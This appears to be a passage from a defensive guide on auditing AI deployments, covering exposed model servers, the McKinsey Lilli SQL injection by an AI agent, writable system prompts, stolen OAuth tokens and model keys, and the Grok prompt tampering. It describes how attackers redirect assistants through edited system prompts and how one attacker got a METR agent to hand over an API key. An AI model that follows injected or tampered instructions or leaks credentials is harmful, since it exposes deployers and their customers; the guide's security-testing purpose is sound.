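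Servers that give AI agents their tools are harder to count. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) examined logins on servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. It located them through FOFA and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected devices, so it may have missed servers behind firewalls or on private networks. An organisation can't rely on such a survey to find its own agent servers, and an intruder already inside its network can reach machines the survey missed.

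### Reachable, visited and harmed

Two recent pieces of evidence suggest that strangers usually probe open servers, and they might be using some of them every day.

The security company Rapid7 scanned open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026 and examined their lists of models, which include any model a stranger has loaded or created there. Cornelißen reports that 4,209 of the 7,675 open servers (54.8%) had signs of outside access. On 3,091 servers, Rapid7 found marker names such as "zzvitals-beacon", some of which included the server's own address. On 1,817, it found models that had come from a bare IP address.

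These markers are good evidence that strangers could change something on the servers, but they don't show what else the strangers did. A visitor who only used a model or read its description would leave nothing in the list, so the true share of servers with visitors could be higher than 54.8%. The share that suffered serious harm could be much lower, because some visitors may have left nothing but a marker.

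*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy servers that Vectoral, a fraud-detection company, put online in late October. The decoys imitated badly configured installations of Ollama, vLLM and LiteLLM (a gateway that passes requests to models from different suppliers). The first malicious request arrived within five hours. Over four weeks, the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses.

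Roughly three quarters of the requests were for information such as the list of models or the software version. Only about 6% of the addresses, some 680, ever sent a request for a model to generate anything. Most visitors were finding out what was available, at least at first. For the tester, the five hours matter more than the 426,832 requests, because they show that a server opened for an afternoon's demonstration can have a visitor that same afternoon, so a deployer may have little time to correct a mistake.

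Decoys have a cost for everyone else's statistics, since an internet-wide scan may count them as exposed servers.

If the retailer's tester finds an open server, they should report separately what a stranger could do there, what strangers did according to the logs, and whether anyone suffered a loss. They should also report how far back the logs go, because finding no sign of misuse in a few days of logs is weak evidence that there was none.

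### A hiring chatbot with a guessable password

A site can have a login that keeps nobody out. McDonald's restaurants used a recruitment site called McHire, where applicants chatted with Olivia, a bot from Paradox.ai. In June 2025, two security researchers looked at the site after reading complaints that Olivia gave nonsensical answers.

Carroll and Curry (2025) recount in *Would you like an IDOR with that?* that they first applied for a job and tried prompt injection on the bot, Olivia. It didn't work, apparently because Olivia could give only preset replies. They then found the login page for restaurant owners, which had a small link for Paradox.ai staff. They entered "123456" as both username and password and became administrators of a test restaurant.

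That account alone gave them little, because the restaurant's employees all worked for Paradox.ai and its job postings were only tests. But they noticed that the system fetched their own test application by number. They tried a lower number and saw a real applicant's details. The endpoint checked that they had logged in, but not whether the record belonged to their restaurant. Programmers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR.

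Carroll and Curry say they could have retrieved the data of more than 64 million people, a figure that presumably comes from the number of their own application, 64,185,742. Paradox.ai's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) says that the researchers downloaded seven chat records, five of which contained personal information, and that no other outsider had used the account. This is compatible with the 64 million figure, which counts the records within reach rather than those taken.

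The password worked because of several ordinary mistakes. Nobody had used the test account since 2019, and Paradox.ai says it should have closed the account. The company had since introduced stricter password rules but never applied them to this account. An outsider could reach the account from the public website, and it gave access to the same system that held real applicants' data. Fixing any one of these mistakes would have stopped this attack, but anyone with a legitimate account could still have exploited the record-number flaw.

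Paradox.ai's penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break in, had missed the flaw in the endpoint. The company had also passed two security audits in 2019. *Poor Passwords Tattle on AI Hiring Bot Maker Paradox.ai* (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025) reports that, when asked how it had passed, the company said its contractors did not have to meet its internal security standards at the time. An audit can be correct about the accounts it covers and still miss a vulnerable account outside its scope.

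The list of accounts from the mapping stage should therefore include test, demonstration and supplier accounts, with each account's last login date. Operators should remove any account that nobody can explain and make sure the rest meet the current password rules, even those created under older rules.

The password stopped working just an hour and 45 minutes after Carroll and Curry reported the problem. But they had struggled to find anyone to tell, because neither company had published a security contact, and they ended up emailing people more or less at random. A test should also check for such a contact, which takes a minute, because a stranger may be the first person to find an opening.

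### The Lilli case

The consulting firm McKinsey launched its internal assistant, Lilli, in 2023. Staff use it to search the firm's research, analyse documents and discuss their work. On 28 February 2026 an AI agent belonging to CodeWall, a small security firm, began testing Lilli from the internet without a login.

CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* says that the agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, 22 of which did not require a login. One of those 22 stored users' searches in a database. It had an old kind of flaw called SQL injection, in which a program treats part of a user's input as part of a command in SQL, a language for controlling databases.

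Lilli's developers had guarded against the usual form of this attack by safely handling the values in a search request, such as the words to look for. But the program copied the field names, which label those values, straight into its database commands. The database's error messages repeated these names, which revealed a little about how the commands worked. After 15 attempts, CodeWall says, the agent was receiving live data. A widely used free scanner had failed to find the flaw.

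CodeWall says the agent could reach 46.5 million chat messages in readable text, 57,000 user accounts, 728,000 files, 3.68 million passages from the documents that Lilli consults, and 95 sets of prompts and model settings. The agent could also read individual employees' search histories by combining the injection with an IDOR flaw. CodeWall says all this took two hours, and its founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the agent's use of AI models cost $20.

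CodeWall reported the flaws to McKinsey on 1 March. According to CodeWall, McKinsey closed the unprotected endpoints the next day, took a development system offline and removed the documentation from public view. CodeWall published its post on 9 March.

Two days later, McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirmed that a researcher had alerted the firm to a vulnerability and said the firm had fixed it within hours. The firm's investigation, with help from an outside forensics company, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised outsider had accessed client data or confidential client information. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times, in *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, that the firm stored the files separately and that they were "never at risk".

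The two sides agree on less than the headlines suggested:

| Subject | CodeWall's account | McKinsey's side |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw | SQL injection through an endpoint with no login | Confirms a vulnerability, without describing it |
| Chat messages | 46.5 million within reach | Gives no figure |
| Files | 728,000, with addresses for downloading them | "Never at risk", according to a person close to the firm |
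| Client data | Staff discussed client work in the exposed chats | No evidence of unauthorised access |
| System prompts | An attacker could have rewritten them | Does not mention them |

So the serious flaw is well established, but the claims about the numbers, the two hours and the ability to rewrite prompts come only from CodeWall. CodeWall sells automated security testing, and its post ends with an invitation to potential customers. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's staff had read and corrected the post before publication. If true, this makes a gross exaggeration less likely, but McKinsey's statement doesn't mention a review.

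In an independent commentary, *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, Kiledjian (2026) considers the attack plausible but its claimed extent unproven. CodeWall published no screenshots or samples of its requests, and its figures might be records the agent retrieved or just totals it read from the database. Kiledjian also doubts the two-hour timeline, because extracting data through this kind of flaw is usually slow. These objections are fair, but they weaken the figures more than the main lesson, since an attacker wouldn't need all 46.5 million messages to do harm.

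Permission is also disputed. Price regards McKinsey's public policy on reporting vulnerabilities as authorisation to test. Kiledjian replies that such a policy doesn't automatically cover exploring a live database, and that nobody has confirmed that Lilli was within its scope. A tester who works for the deployer can avoid this dispute by agreeing on the scope in writing.

Price also told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration tests had missed the flaw for more than two years. Paradox.ai's tests had missed its faulty endpoint too. Anyone judging such a test should ask how many endpoints the testers listed, how many they tried without a login, and whether they varied the field names as well as the values. Without these details, a clean report may mean only that a scanner found none of the flaws it was built to detect.

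### Why writable prompts give control over answers

CodeWall says that Lilli's system prompts were in the same database as the chats, and that the injection let an attacker write to the database as well as read it. It does not say that its agent changed a prompt, but doing so would have caused a different kind of damage from a leak.

Whenever someone asks an assistant a question, the software fetches the system prompt and sends it to the model along with the question. If an attacker has edited the stored copy, the model receives the attacker's instructions where the deployer's should be. A single edit can affect every later conversation that uses the prompt, until someone notices.

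At the retailer, an attacker who reads the prompt database learns the refund rules. If the attacker can also edit the database, the assistant might tell supervisors, in its usual summaries, that televisions bought before March qualify for a full refund without a photo. At a consulting firm, an altered prompt could lead the assistant to favour one supplier in every market analysis, or to insert confidential details into text that staff send to clients. CodeWall lists risks like these, along with the removal of the assistant's safety rules.

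A better model would help little against an edited system prompt. In prompt injection, a model may have some chance of recognising that an instruction comes from a stranger's email. An edited system prompt gives no sign of its real source, and a more obedient model might follow it more reliably. A model might still question an absurd instruction or refuse a plainly harmful one, but a false refund rule is neither absurd nor plainly harmful.

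D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, makes the same point about the rest of the database. An attacker who changes the labels on documents can alter which of them the assistant finds, and one who changes the access rules might get it to include another employee's searches in an ordinary answer. D'Angelo co-founded Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, so he also has a commercial interest, but his argument doesn't depend on CodeWall's figures.

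This control has limits. Lilli cites its sources, so a careful consultant could open a cited document and find that it doesn't support the answer. Some of the instructions may also be in the program's code, where changes to the database wouldn't affect them. And write access to one part of a database doesn't always extend to the rest. An endpoint that saves searches needs permission to add to the search history, not to change prompts. If Lilli's developers had given it only that permission, the injection might have exposed or damaged the search history without changing the prompts.

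### Who can change what, and who would know

The third step is to find every stored item that shapes the assistant's answers. These include the system prompts, the documents, the rules for choosing among documents, and the settings that select the model. Chat logs belong on the list because they hold confidential material and because some assistants read earlier conversations before answering.

For each item, the tester records where it is and which people and programs can change it. Programs are easy to overlook. At the retailer, only two administrators are supposed to edit prompts, but the assistant's own software connects to the same database. If that connection has full rights, a flaw in any endpoint that uses it could give a stranger the same access as the administrators. The tester can check this faster by reading the database's list of permissions than by interviewing staff.

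A table for the retailer might start like this:

| Item | Who should change it | What the tester might find |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Two administrators | The chat software can edit it too |
| Refund policy documents | Head of customer service | All 40 staff can replace a file |
| Order notes | Service staff | Customers' text goes in unchecked |
| Chat logs | Nobody, except to delete old ones | A test copy from last year is still online |

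The retailer could fix the first problem by giving the chat software read-only access to prompts. It could also delete old chats on a schedule so that attackers can't steal them later. Few companies need to keep every conversation since launch.

The final step is to check whether changes leave a trace. CodeWall claims that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian calls this too absolute, because some organisations record every change to a database or keep earlier versions of their settings. Whether McKinsey did so isn't public. CodeWall's warning is still a reasonable description of what can happen, because editing a database row doesn't require a new software release, and a deployer that reviews only its releases would miss the edit.

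The best way to find out whether anyone would notice a changed prompt is to change one. With permission, the tester makes a harmless edit, such as adding a full stop, ideally in a copy of the system that has the same logging. The tester then waits to see whether anybody notices, and checks whether the log includes the time, the account and the old wording. The tester should try one edit through the administrators' page and another through the software's own database connection, because many systems record only what people do on the page, and an intruder is least likely to use that route.

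The log also has to be stored where an intruder can't reach it. If it is in the same database as the prompts, anyone with full write access can change a prompt and then erase the log entry. A simple extra safeguard is to keep an approved copy of each prompt elsewhere and have a program compare it with the live one every few minutes. This catches an unauthorised edit even if the log fails, but not a bad change that an administrator has approved.

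### What official guidance asks for

In April 2024 the US National Security Agency published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* with other US agencies and partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is for organisations that run AI systems someone else developed. It tells them to require authentication (establishing who is asking) and authorisation (establishing what that person may do) on any API they expose, and to check the data that arrives through it. The hiring chatbot authenticated users badly and did not check what they were authorised to do.

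The guidance also recommends that deployers keep code, models and configurations under version control, with restricted access and a record of changes, and watch for unauthorised changes to a model's settings. A system prompt should count as a setting, but a deployer that treats prompts as ordinary text could easily leave them out. The agencies recommend penetration tests by outside experts as well. Both cases above are reasons to check what such a test covered before relying on it.

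For self-hosted models, Xie and colleagues advise operators to let the program accept requests only from its own machine where possible, and to put any remote access behind a login or a private network connection. They add that a login on the chat page is not enough if the API behind it can still be reached separately. The tester can check this by sending a request directly to the API.

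## How to trace connected services and the access they hold

An attacker can reach a company's data through an outside service that an employee has connected, even if the company has no exposed server. Many AI tools are useful only when they can read a person's mail, files or calendar, so they ask for access when the person signs up. Each grant of access adds the supplier's computers to the company's attack surface, and the security team may never have heard of the supplier.

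### How consent becomes a stored token

Suppose a supervisor at the retailer wants to use an AI tool to turn sales figures into slides. She clicks "Continue with Google" on the tool's website and picks her work account. This sign-in gives the tool little more than her name and email address. Further access comes through OAuth, a standard that lets one service act in a person's account on another service.

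The tool sends her browser to Google with a list of the permissions it requests, known as scopes. She logs in on Google's page, so the tool never receives her password. Google then shows a consent screen that describes the scopes, such as reading her calendar or editing all her files. If she agrees, Google sends the tool a one-time code, which the tool exchanges for OAuth tokens that let it access her account.

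The tool usually receives an access token, which works for about an hour, and a refresh token, which lets it fetch new access tokens without asking her again, possibly for years. The supplier stores the refresh token on its own servers so that the tool can keep working while she is away.

The scope determines which actions a connected tool may take, and the user's own access rights determine which data it can reach. Permission to read "all files" includes every file that a colleague has shared with the user, which may be many more than the user remembers.

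Google checks her password and any second factor when she gives consent, but not each time the tool presents a token, so a thief who copies the token from the supplier needs neither. Using a refresh token normally also requires a secret that belongs to the tool, but an intruder on the supplier's servers may well find both the token and the secret.

The token can also remain valid after she has made one set of slides and forgotten the tool. Closing her account with the supplier doesn't necessarily cancel the token at Google. Google cancels refresh tokens after six months without use, and it cancels those that can read Gmail when the user changes her password. But a token that covers only her files can still work after a password change, and a tool that copies those files every night keeps its token in use. One click on a consent screen covers everything the tool does until someone revokes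 the grant, unlike the approvals that some agents request before each action.

### The Vercel and Context AI case

In April 2026, Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for software developers, disclosed a break-in that began with a token of this kind. The token came from Context AI (also written Context.ai), a small company that makes AI tools for office work.

According to Context AI's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), the company released a self-serve "AI Office Suite" in June 2025. Its agents could build documents and presentations, and users could let them act in other applications through another outside service. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's settings appear to have allowed this.

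In March 2026, Context AI found an intruder in the cloud environment behind the product. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and shut the environment down. It learned only in April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken some users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown. The intruder had apparently used one of them to enter Google Workspace, Vercel's mail and document system.

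According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account. From there the attacker moved through internal systems and decrypted customers' environment variables, the settings in which applications keep passwords and API keys. The attacker got variables that customers had not marked as "sensitive", a Vercel option that prevented anyone from reading a variable back.

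Vercel first identified a small group of affected customers and later found a few more accounts. It closed the incident on 16 October, six months after disclosing it.

Several people could have broken this chain:

| Link | Decision that could have broken it | Who could have made it |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up with a work account | Try the tool with an empty test account | The employee |
| "Allow All" | Grant less, or design the tool to ask for less | The employee or Context AI |
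| No block on the grant | Require an administrator's approval for broad scopes | Vercel |
| Tokens within an intruder's reach | Delete unused tokens and keep the decryption key for the rest elsewhere | Context AI |
| Tokens that still worked after the theft | Cancel every token as soon as the March break-in came to light | Context AI |
| A Google account that led to a Vercel account | Require a separate physical security key for the second account | Vercel |
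| Readable customer secrets | Make stored values unreadable by default | Vercel |

Administrator approval looks like the most dependable of these because it doesn't rely on each employee reading a consent screen carefully. Cancelling the tokens in March might have been too late, since neither company says when the attacker first used one. The companies also don't explain how a token for Google services gave the attacker control of the whole account, so it is hard to be sure a separate security key would have stopped the next step.

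The two accounts are compatible, but each company emphasizes the other's role. Vercel describes a compromised third-party tool "used by a Vercel employee" and calls the attacker highly sophisticated. It mentions neither the "Allow All" grant nor its own consent settings. Context AI mentions both and stresses that Vercel was not its customer. It also says it "detected and stopped" the March incident, which is true of the intrusion into its cloud environment but not of the stolen tokens.

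An investigator at another company would need the statements from both Vercel and Context AI. Vercel published the identifier of Context AI's OAuth app and urged administrators to search for it, because the theft might affect hundreds of users at many organisations. Context AI's statement shows why the search matters even at companies that have never paid Context AI.

The security company Trend Micro (2026) recommends treating OAuth apps as third-party vendors and eliminating long-lived secrets. It also notes that the readable variables made the damage worse. The readable variables and the consent were separate failures, and a deployer could fix each independently.

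### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Vercel was exposed through a tool it had never bought. In August 2025, attackers had used the same kind of token against customers of another tool, Drift. Drift is a chat assistant for company websites, owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, the database where they kept sales contacts and support requests.

Salesloft said an intruder had access to its account on GitHub, a service for storing program code, between March and June 2025. The intruder later reached Drift's cloud environment and took customers' OAuth tokens. Google's threat researchers found that the intruder used the tokens between 8 and 18 August to export large amounts of data from Salesforce, then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled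 Drift's tokens on 20 August.

The victims included the security companies Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, so security expertise alone did not prevent the theft. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all. The tokens were there because customers and staff sometimes paste them into support requests.

Requiring an administrator's approval would have helped little here, since administrators had presumably approved Drift already. A company that controls only who may consent is still exposed to attacks through the suppliers it has chosen. A narrower scope, an alarm on unusually large exports, or a rule against keeping passwords in support requests could have reduced the harm.

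The same trust can exist without an OAuth token. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes an attacker who used credentials from the cloud account of Qubole, a data-processing supplier, between 14 and 26 October 2026. Customers had created roles in their own Amazon cloud accounts that trusted Qubole's account. The attacker assumed those roles, collected secrets and read stored data. A search limited to OAuth grants would not have found this access, so a tester also has to list the cloud roles that outsiders can assume.

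### Stolen keys to AI models

Deployers also give their suppliers keys to AI models. Each key is a string of characters that the model's provider uses to identify which account to bill. Anyone who copies it can usually run the model from anywhere, at the account holder's expense. Thieves use stolen keys themselves or sell access to others, a crime that security companies call "LLMjacking".

This problem dates back to at least 2024, when the security firm Sysdig estimated that stolen cloud credentials could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day, according to reports summarised in the AI Incident Database. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) cites incident responders at Mandiant, a Google company, who put the bill at more than $100,000 in a single day in some cases. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) also describes underground markets for these credentials.

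METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, has published an account of such a theft. In March 2026 one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server that held a METR key for publicly available models. The researcher had put the server behind a Google login, but a flaw in the AI-written application silently switched the login off. METR (2026) suspects that the attacker found the site by searching lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents.

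The attacker asked an agent for the key, then added a way to get back into the server. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model credits. A better model might have refused to reveal the key. But the server didn't need to be public or to hold METR's credentials, and changing either would also have stopped this theft.

METR explains why nobody noticed sooner. Its staff were used to heavy usage and to odd error messages, many of them spurious. Some staff could not see data in the usage dashboard on requests that the provider had refused for exceeding a limit. The provider had given METR the credits for free, so nobody saw an unexpectedly high bill, and at the time METR had no way to set a spending limit on such a key. Since then, METR has added spending alerts where possible, tightened its rules on putting credentials on personal machines, and begun to review applications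 before researchers make them public.

The thefts in autumn 2026 were larger because the attackers targeted companies that held many customers' keys. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) listed nine platforms that disclosed incidents in October and added three more by 3 November. The list counts disclosures, so it doesn't establish that the same people were behind every incident or that keys were stolen each time.

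Railway, which hosts applications for developers, has given one of the fullest accounts of a breach. According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), at 07:28 on 20 October an attacker exploited an unknown flaw in the servers that build customers' software and obtained an internal credential. An alarm reached an engineer six and a half hours later. Railway replaced the credential that evening, but the attacker had already copied the company's internal code and found a second way in. Railway removed the attacker the next morning, about 26 hours after the first exploit.

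By then the attacker had decrypted variables from at most 1.85% of customer workspaces, about 100,000 of them. Railway believes the attacker wanted keys to AI models for resale. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* reports that thieves used the keys to run up about $740,000 of unauthorised AI use, which is consistent with that motive.

In its first notice, *Security Disclosure* (Cooper, 2026), Railway told all users to replace their keys and said it had asked AI providers to cancel keys themselves. Railway had also paused deployments, so users couldn't release new versions of their applications. A customer who cancelled a key during the pause might therefore have been unable to give the running application a new one. A deployer should find out in advance whether it can change a key while its hosting company has paused deployments.

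Other disclosures from the same period show what happens when nobody cancels an old credential:

- **Zeabur**, another hosting platform, had administrator tokens with no expiry date. Heaton (2026), in *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys*, reports that the company had not changed them since January 2024 and missed them when it replaced credentials after a breach in August. In October an attacker used leaked internal credentials to read about 3.2 million variables from 321,810 accounts.
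- **LiteLLM**, the gateway that passes requests to different models, accidentally published a master key in May. Its staff removed the file but did not cancel the key, as Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, recounts. An attacker used it in October to take control of the project's code and release a version that stole users' credentials. Downloads reached about 49,000.
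- **OpenCode**, whose Console service stores a team's model keys, said that an attacker might have obtained the keys of 1.4% of its users. Heaton warns that deleting a key from Console does not cancel it, because only the model's provider can do that. One user reported a loss of $1,700.

Northflank, a fourth platform, told customers on 30 October to assume the attacker had decrypted all their variables. It later said users had reported unauthorised use of their AI keys, according to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026). The company had not disclosed how many customers were affected.

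A month without visible misuse after a theft is weak evidence that a key is safe. *Cloud Threat Highlights*, the security company Wiz's report on the first half of 2026, says that groups used credentials months after someone else had stolen them. Unless the owner has cancelled the key, someone may still buy it and use it.

### Access to Anthropic's business systems

Suppliers can expose even a company that builds its own models. On 26 October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up, disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into internal systems at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, through third-party software for sales, human resources and IT. In a draft report that the Washington Post reviewed, Cathedral said the agents took less than 12 hours.

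Cathedral was taking part in an Anthropic programme that invites outsiders to look for weaknesses. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Former DOGE Staffers’ New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* that, according to Anthropic, the researchers had first spent several days trying and failing to breach its software directly. If so, the 12 hours don't include those attempts. The failures also suggest that the suppliers' software was the easier route, at least for this team.

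Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of its systems, including business contact details and some basic user account records. It said the researchers did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model). Cathedral claimed access to salaries, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. These claims can all be true, because a company can protect its model weights and still discuss its plans in an ordinary chat application.

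Anthropic told reporters that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of overstating the national security implications and of not disclosing all its testing. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic’s Business Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) notes that nobody has named the software vendors or the flaws.

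So we can't tell from the case whether a stored token, a weak password or a programming error allowed the access. But it does show that a list of "AI systems" is too narrow a starting point. The retailer's refund assistant might be secure while a recruitment tool gives a stranger the supervisors' names, telephone numbers and work schedules.

### Auditing the grants

An audit starts with the services that grant the access. Administrators of Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 can list the outside apps that staff have connected and the scopes each app holds. Salesforce, GitHub and similar services keep their own lists. Asking staff which tools they use also helps, but they are likely to forget a tool they used only once.

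For each grant the tester records the person who gave consent, a current owner who can explain what it is for, the scopes and the date of last use. The start of the retailer's list might look like this:

| Connected service | Owner | Access | Last use | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund assistant | Head of customer service | Read orders; send replies | Today | Keep |
| Meeting note-taker | A supervisor | Read her calendar and all her files | Yesterday | Replace with calendar access only |
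| Slide maker | An employee who left in May | Edit and delete all files | 11 months ago | Revoke |
| Old website chat tool | Nobody | Export all customer records | This morning | Investigate now |

The last row is the most important to check. "Last use" means some program presented a token, not that an employee opened the tool. If the retailer stopped using the chat tool two years ago and its token was active this morning, the supplier may have left an old program running, or a thief may have the token. The tester should save the logs and check which network addresses the requests came from. If theft looks possible, the administrator should revoke the token at once, even if the investigation has barely started.

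Recent use doesn't prove that the other tools are safe either. Someone using a token stolen from the note-taker's supplier could look much like the note-taker itself. An unfamiliar network address or a sudden large download would be better evidence of misuse than the date of last use.

Scopes also need testing in practice, because a service may accept a credential for more than its owner intended. Railway meant its build credential only for completing builds, but the internal system that scheduled those builds treated its holder as a trusted client. Through that system, the attacker read records of other builds, including customers' secrets. With permission, the tester can try a credential against neighbouring services to see which accept it.

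The same list should cover cloud roles that suppliers can assume and keys stored with hosting companies. For model-access keys, Heaton recommends using a separate key for each tool and setting a spending limit with the model's provider. Separate keys make it easier to tell which supplier leaked a key. A limit set in an intermediary's dashboard doesn't apply when a thief uses the key elsewhere.

The administrator must next revoke the access at the service that issued it, which is Google for the slide maker and the model's provider for a model key. The administrator should also change any passwords or keys that the revoked token could read, because copies made earlier would still work. Vercel similarly told its customers that deleting a project was not enough, because a stolen secret might still give access to their production systems.

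Timing one credential replacement from start to finish is worthwhile because it will usually reveal a program that nobody knew was using the old key. Heaton suggests fixing the process if replacing an important credential takes more than an hour or breaks something. The one-hour limit is a rule of thumb.

Finally, the deployer restricts who may consent, so that the list doesn't fill up again. It can block all unapproved apps, or let staff approve apps that request only a name and email address while an administrator reviews the rest. The second policy is probably better for most companies, because a total ban with no quick way to ask for an exception pushes people towards personal accounts, where the company can't see the grants.

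To check that the restriction works, the tester can register a harmless app that requests broad file access and try to approve it from an ordinary staff test account. If the attempt succeeds, the company has the kind of setting that Context AI described at Vercel, regardless of its written policy.

### Tools that nobody bought

A company's supplier register may not contain all this information, because it usually grows out of purchasing. Someone requests a product, the security team sends a questionnaire, and the finance department pays an invoice. An employee who signs up for a free tool triggers none of these steps. Vercel could have recorded every purchase in its register and still had no entry for Context AI.

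Registers also tend to list companies, but the risk depends on each grant of access. A Drift customer could not have learned from the entry "Salesloft, approved" which records the chat assistant could export. A supplier may also depend on others, as Context AI did when it used another company's service to connect its agents to users' applications.

The tester can compare the register with the list of grants. If a service has a grant but no entry in the register, an employee probably adopted it alone. A supplier with an entry but no visible grant may have no access, or it may get in another way, such as through a cloud role, a stored key or a staff account held by one of its workers. An attacker who deceives that worker could use the staff account to get in.

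Trend Micro advises treating every OAuth app as a vendor. If that meant a full questionnaire for each app, a company with 300 connected apps could spend months on it while the most dangerous token stayed valid. It makes more sense to start with the apps that can read everyone's mail, export customer records or change the assistant's instructions, and to skip the questionnaire and revoke any app that nobody can explain.

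## How to examine the roles of staff, contractors and suppliers

The administrator who revokes a token can usually issue a new one. An attacker who finds no forgotten token to steal may therefore target the administrator with a forged request, a bribe or a threat. The same methods could work on anyone with power over the system, so the tester now examines the people on the map role by role.

### The role-by-role review

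For each role, the tester identifies the most harmful change one person could make alone, during an ordinary shift, with their existing access rights. The tester then finds out who would notice the change and how soon. Finally, the tester considers how an outsider could get the person to make the change or could impersonate them.

Permission lists are a better guide than job titles to what a person can change. To find out who would notice a change, the tester can look at the last real one of the same kind and check who else knew about it at the time. If nobody did, the deployer can't count on colleagues to spot the next one.

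The review of the online retailer might produce this table:

| Role | Most harmful change one person could make | Who might notice | How an attacker could use the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt editor | Rewrite the refund rules for every customer | The other editor, if she reads the change log | A forged request from the head of customer service |
| Account administrator | Give a stranger a supervisor's rights and switch off logging | Perhaps nobody | A bribe, or a call from someone posing as the model supplier |
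| Supervisor | Approve false claims above £100 | The finance department, at the end of the month | A threat, or a share of the money |
| Help desk worker | Reset a supervisor's password | The supervisor, when her old password fails | A caller who sounds locked out and desperate |
| Contractor | Keep a working account after the job ends | Probably nobody at the retailer | A friend who asks to borrow the login |
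| Supplier's employee | Export the customer data that the supplier holds | The supplier, which decides when to tell the retailer | A text message with a link to a false login page |

The retailer's two administrators each hold the first two roles, so either could change the refund rules and then hide the change. The table also shows that the retailer would learn of misuse by another company's staff later than misuse by its own, or not at all.

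Some staff will hear these questions as an accusation. It helps to ask how a stranger might trick or pressure someone in their job, since many of them will already have received odd requests.

### Prompt editors: the Grok change

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs the chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the bot's system prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. The next day xAI announced that the change was unauthorised. "Our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented," it said, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

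xAI had a review process, but someone could change the live prompt without going through it. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* notes that the company did not disclose who was responsible. xAI's description would fit either an employee acting alone or an intruder using an employee's account. As with the writable prompts at McKinsey, a single edit could affect every conversation.

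xAI announced three measures, which IT-Online quotes from its statement. It would publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to ensure that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review, and a team would watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

Of these measures, only the added checks could prevent a repeat. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders spot a strange instruction, but only if the model receives the same text that is published, and someone who can bypass the review may be able to bypass publication too. The monitoring team could shorten an incident, but it would work best when the answers are as conspicuous as these were. An edit that made Grok's answers slightly more favorable to one company might have gone unnoticed for months.

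It was also the second such incident in about three months. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had blamed an unauthorised change in February for Grok's brief censorship of some sources. According to The Decoder, xAI said a former OpenAI employee had made the February change. Whatever xAI did after that did not prevent the change in May. If a deployer says it has "tightened the process" since an incident, a tester should use one editor's account to try to publish a harmless prompt change in a test copy without a second person's approval.

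### Suppliers' employees: the Mixpanel breach

OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to study how people used its website for developers. Mixpanel's *Our response to a recent security incident* says the company detected a smishing campaign (phishing by text message) on 8 November 2025. Mixpanel doesn't describe the messages or say who fell for one. But it replaced compromised credentials and reset every employee's password, which fits an attack that began with its staff.

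According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel discovered on 9 November that an attacker had exported a dataset. The dataset included the names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers of some OpenAI customers, but no passwords, API keys or chats. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating and shared the dataset on 25 November, 16 days after discovering the theft. Until then, OpenAI presumably couldn't tell exactly whom to warn. OpenAI published its statement on 26 November. In December it clarified that the theft had also affected some ChatGPT users, such as people who had submitted help requests, and said it had notified everyone affected.

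OpenAI stressed, accurately, that this was not a breach of its own systems. Its customers were still at risk, because the attacker had deceived another company's staff and obtained details, such as a customer's name and her organisation's account number, that could make a fraudulent email convincing. OpenAI warned its customers to expect such emails.

OpenAI dropped Mixpanel and announced wider security reviews of its suppliers. These are reasonable steps, but a false text message could also deceive employees at the next analytics company. Sending the supplier less data is more dependable. An analytics service can usually count visits using a random number instead of a name and email address, which protects customers even if an employee is deceived.

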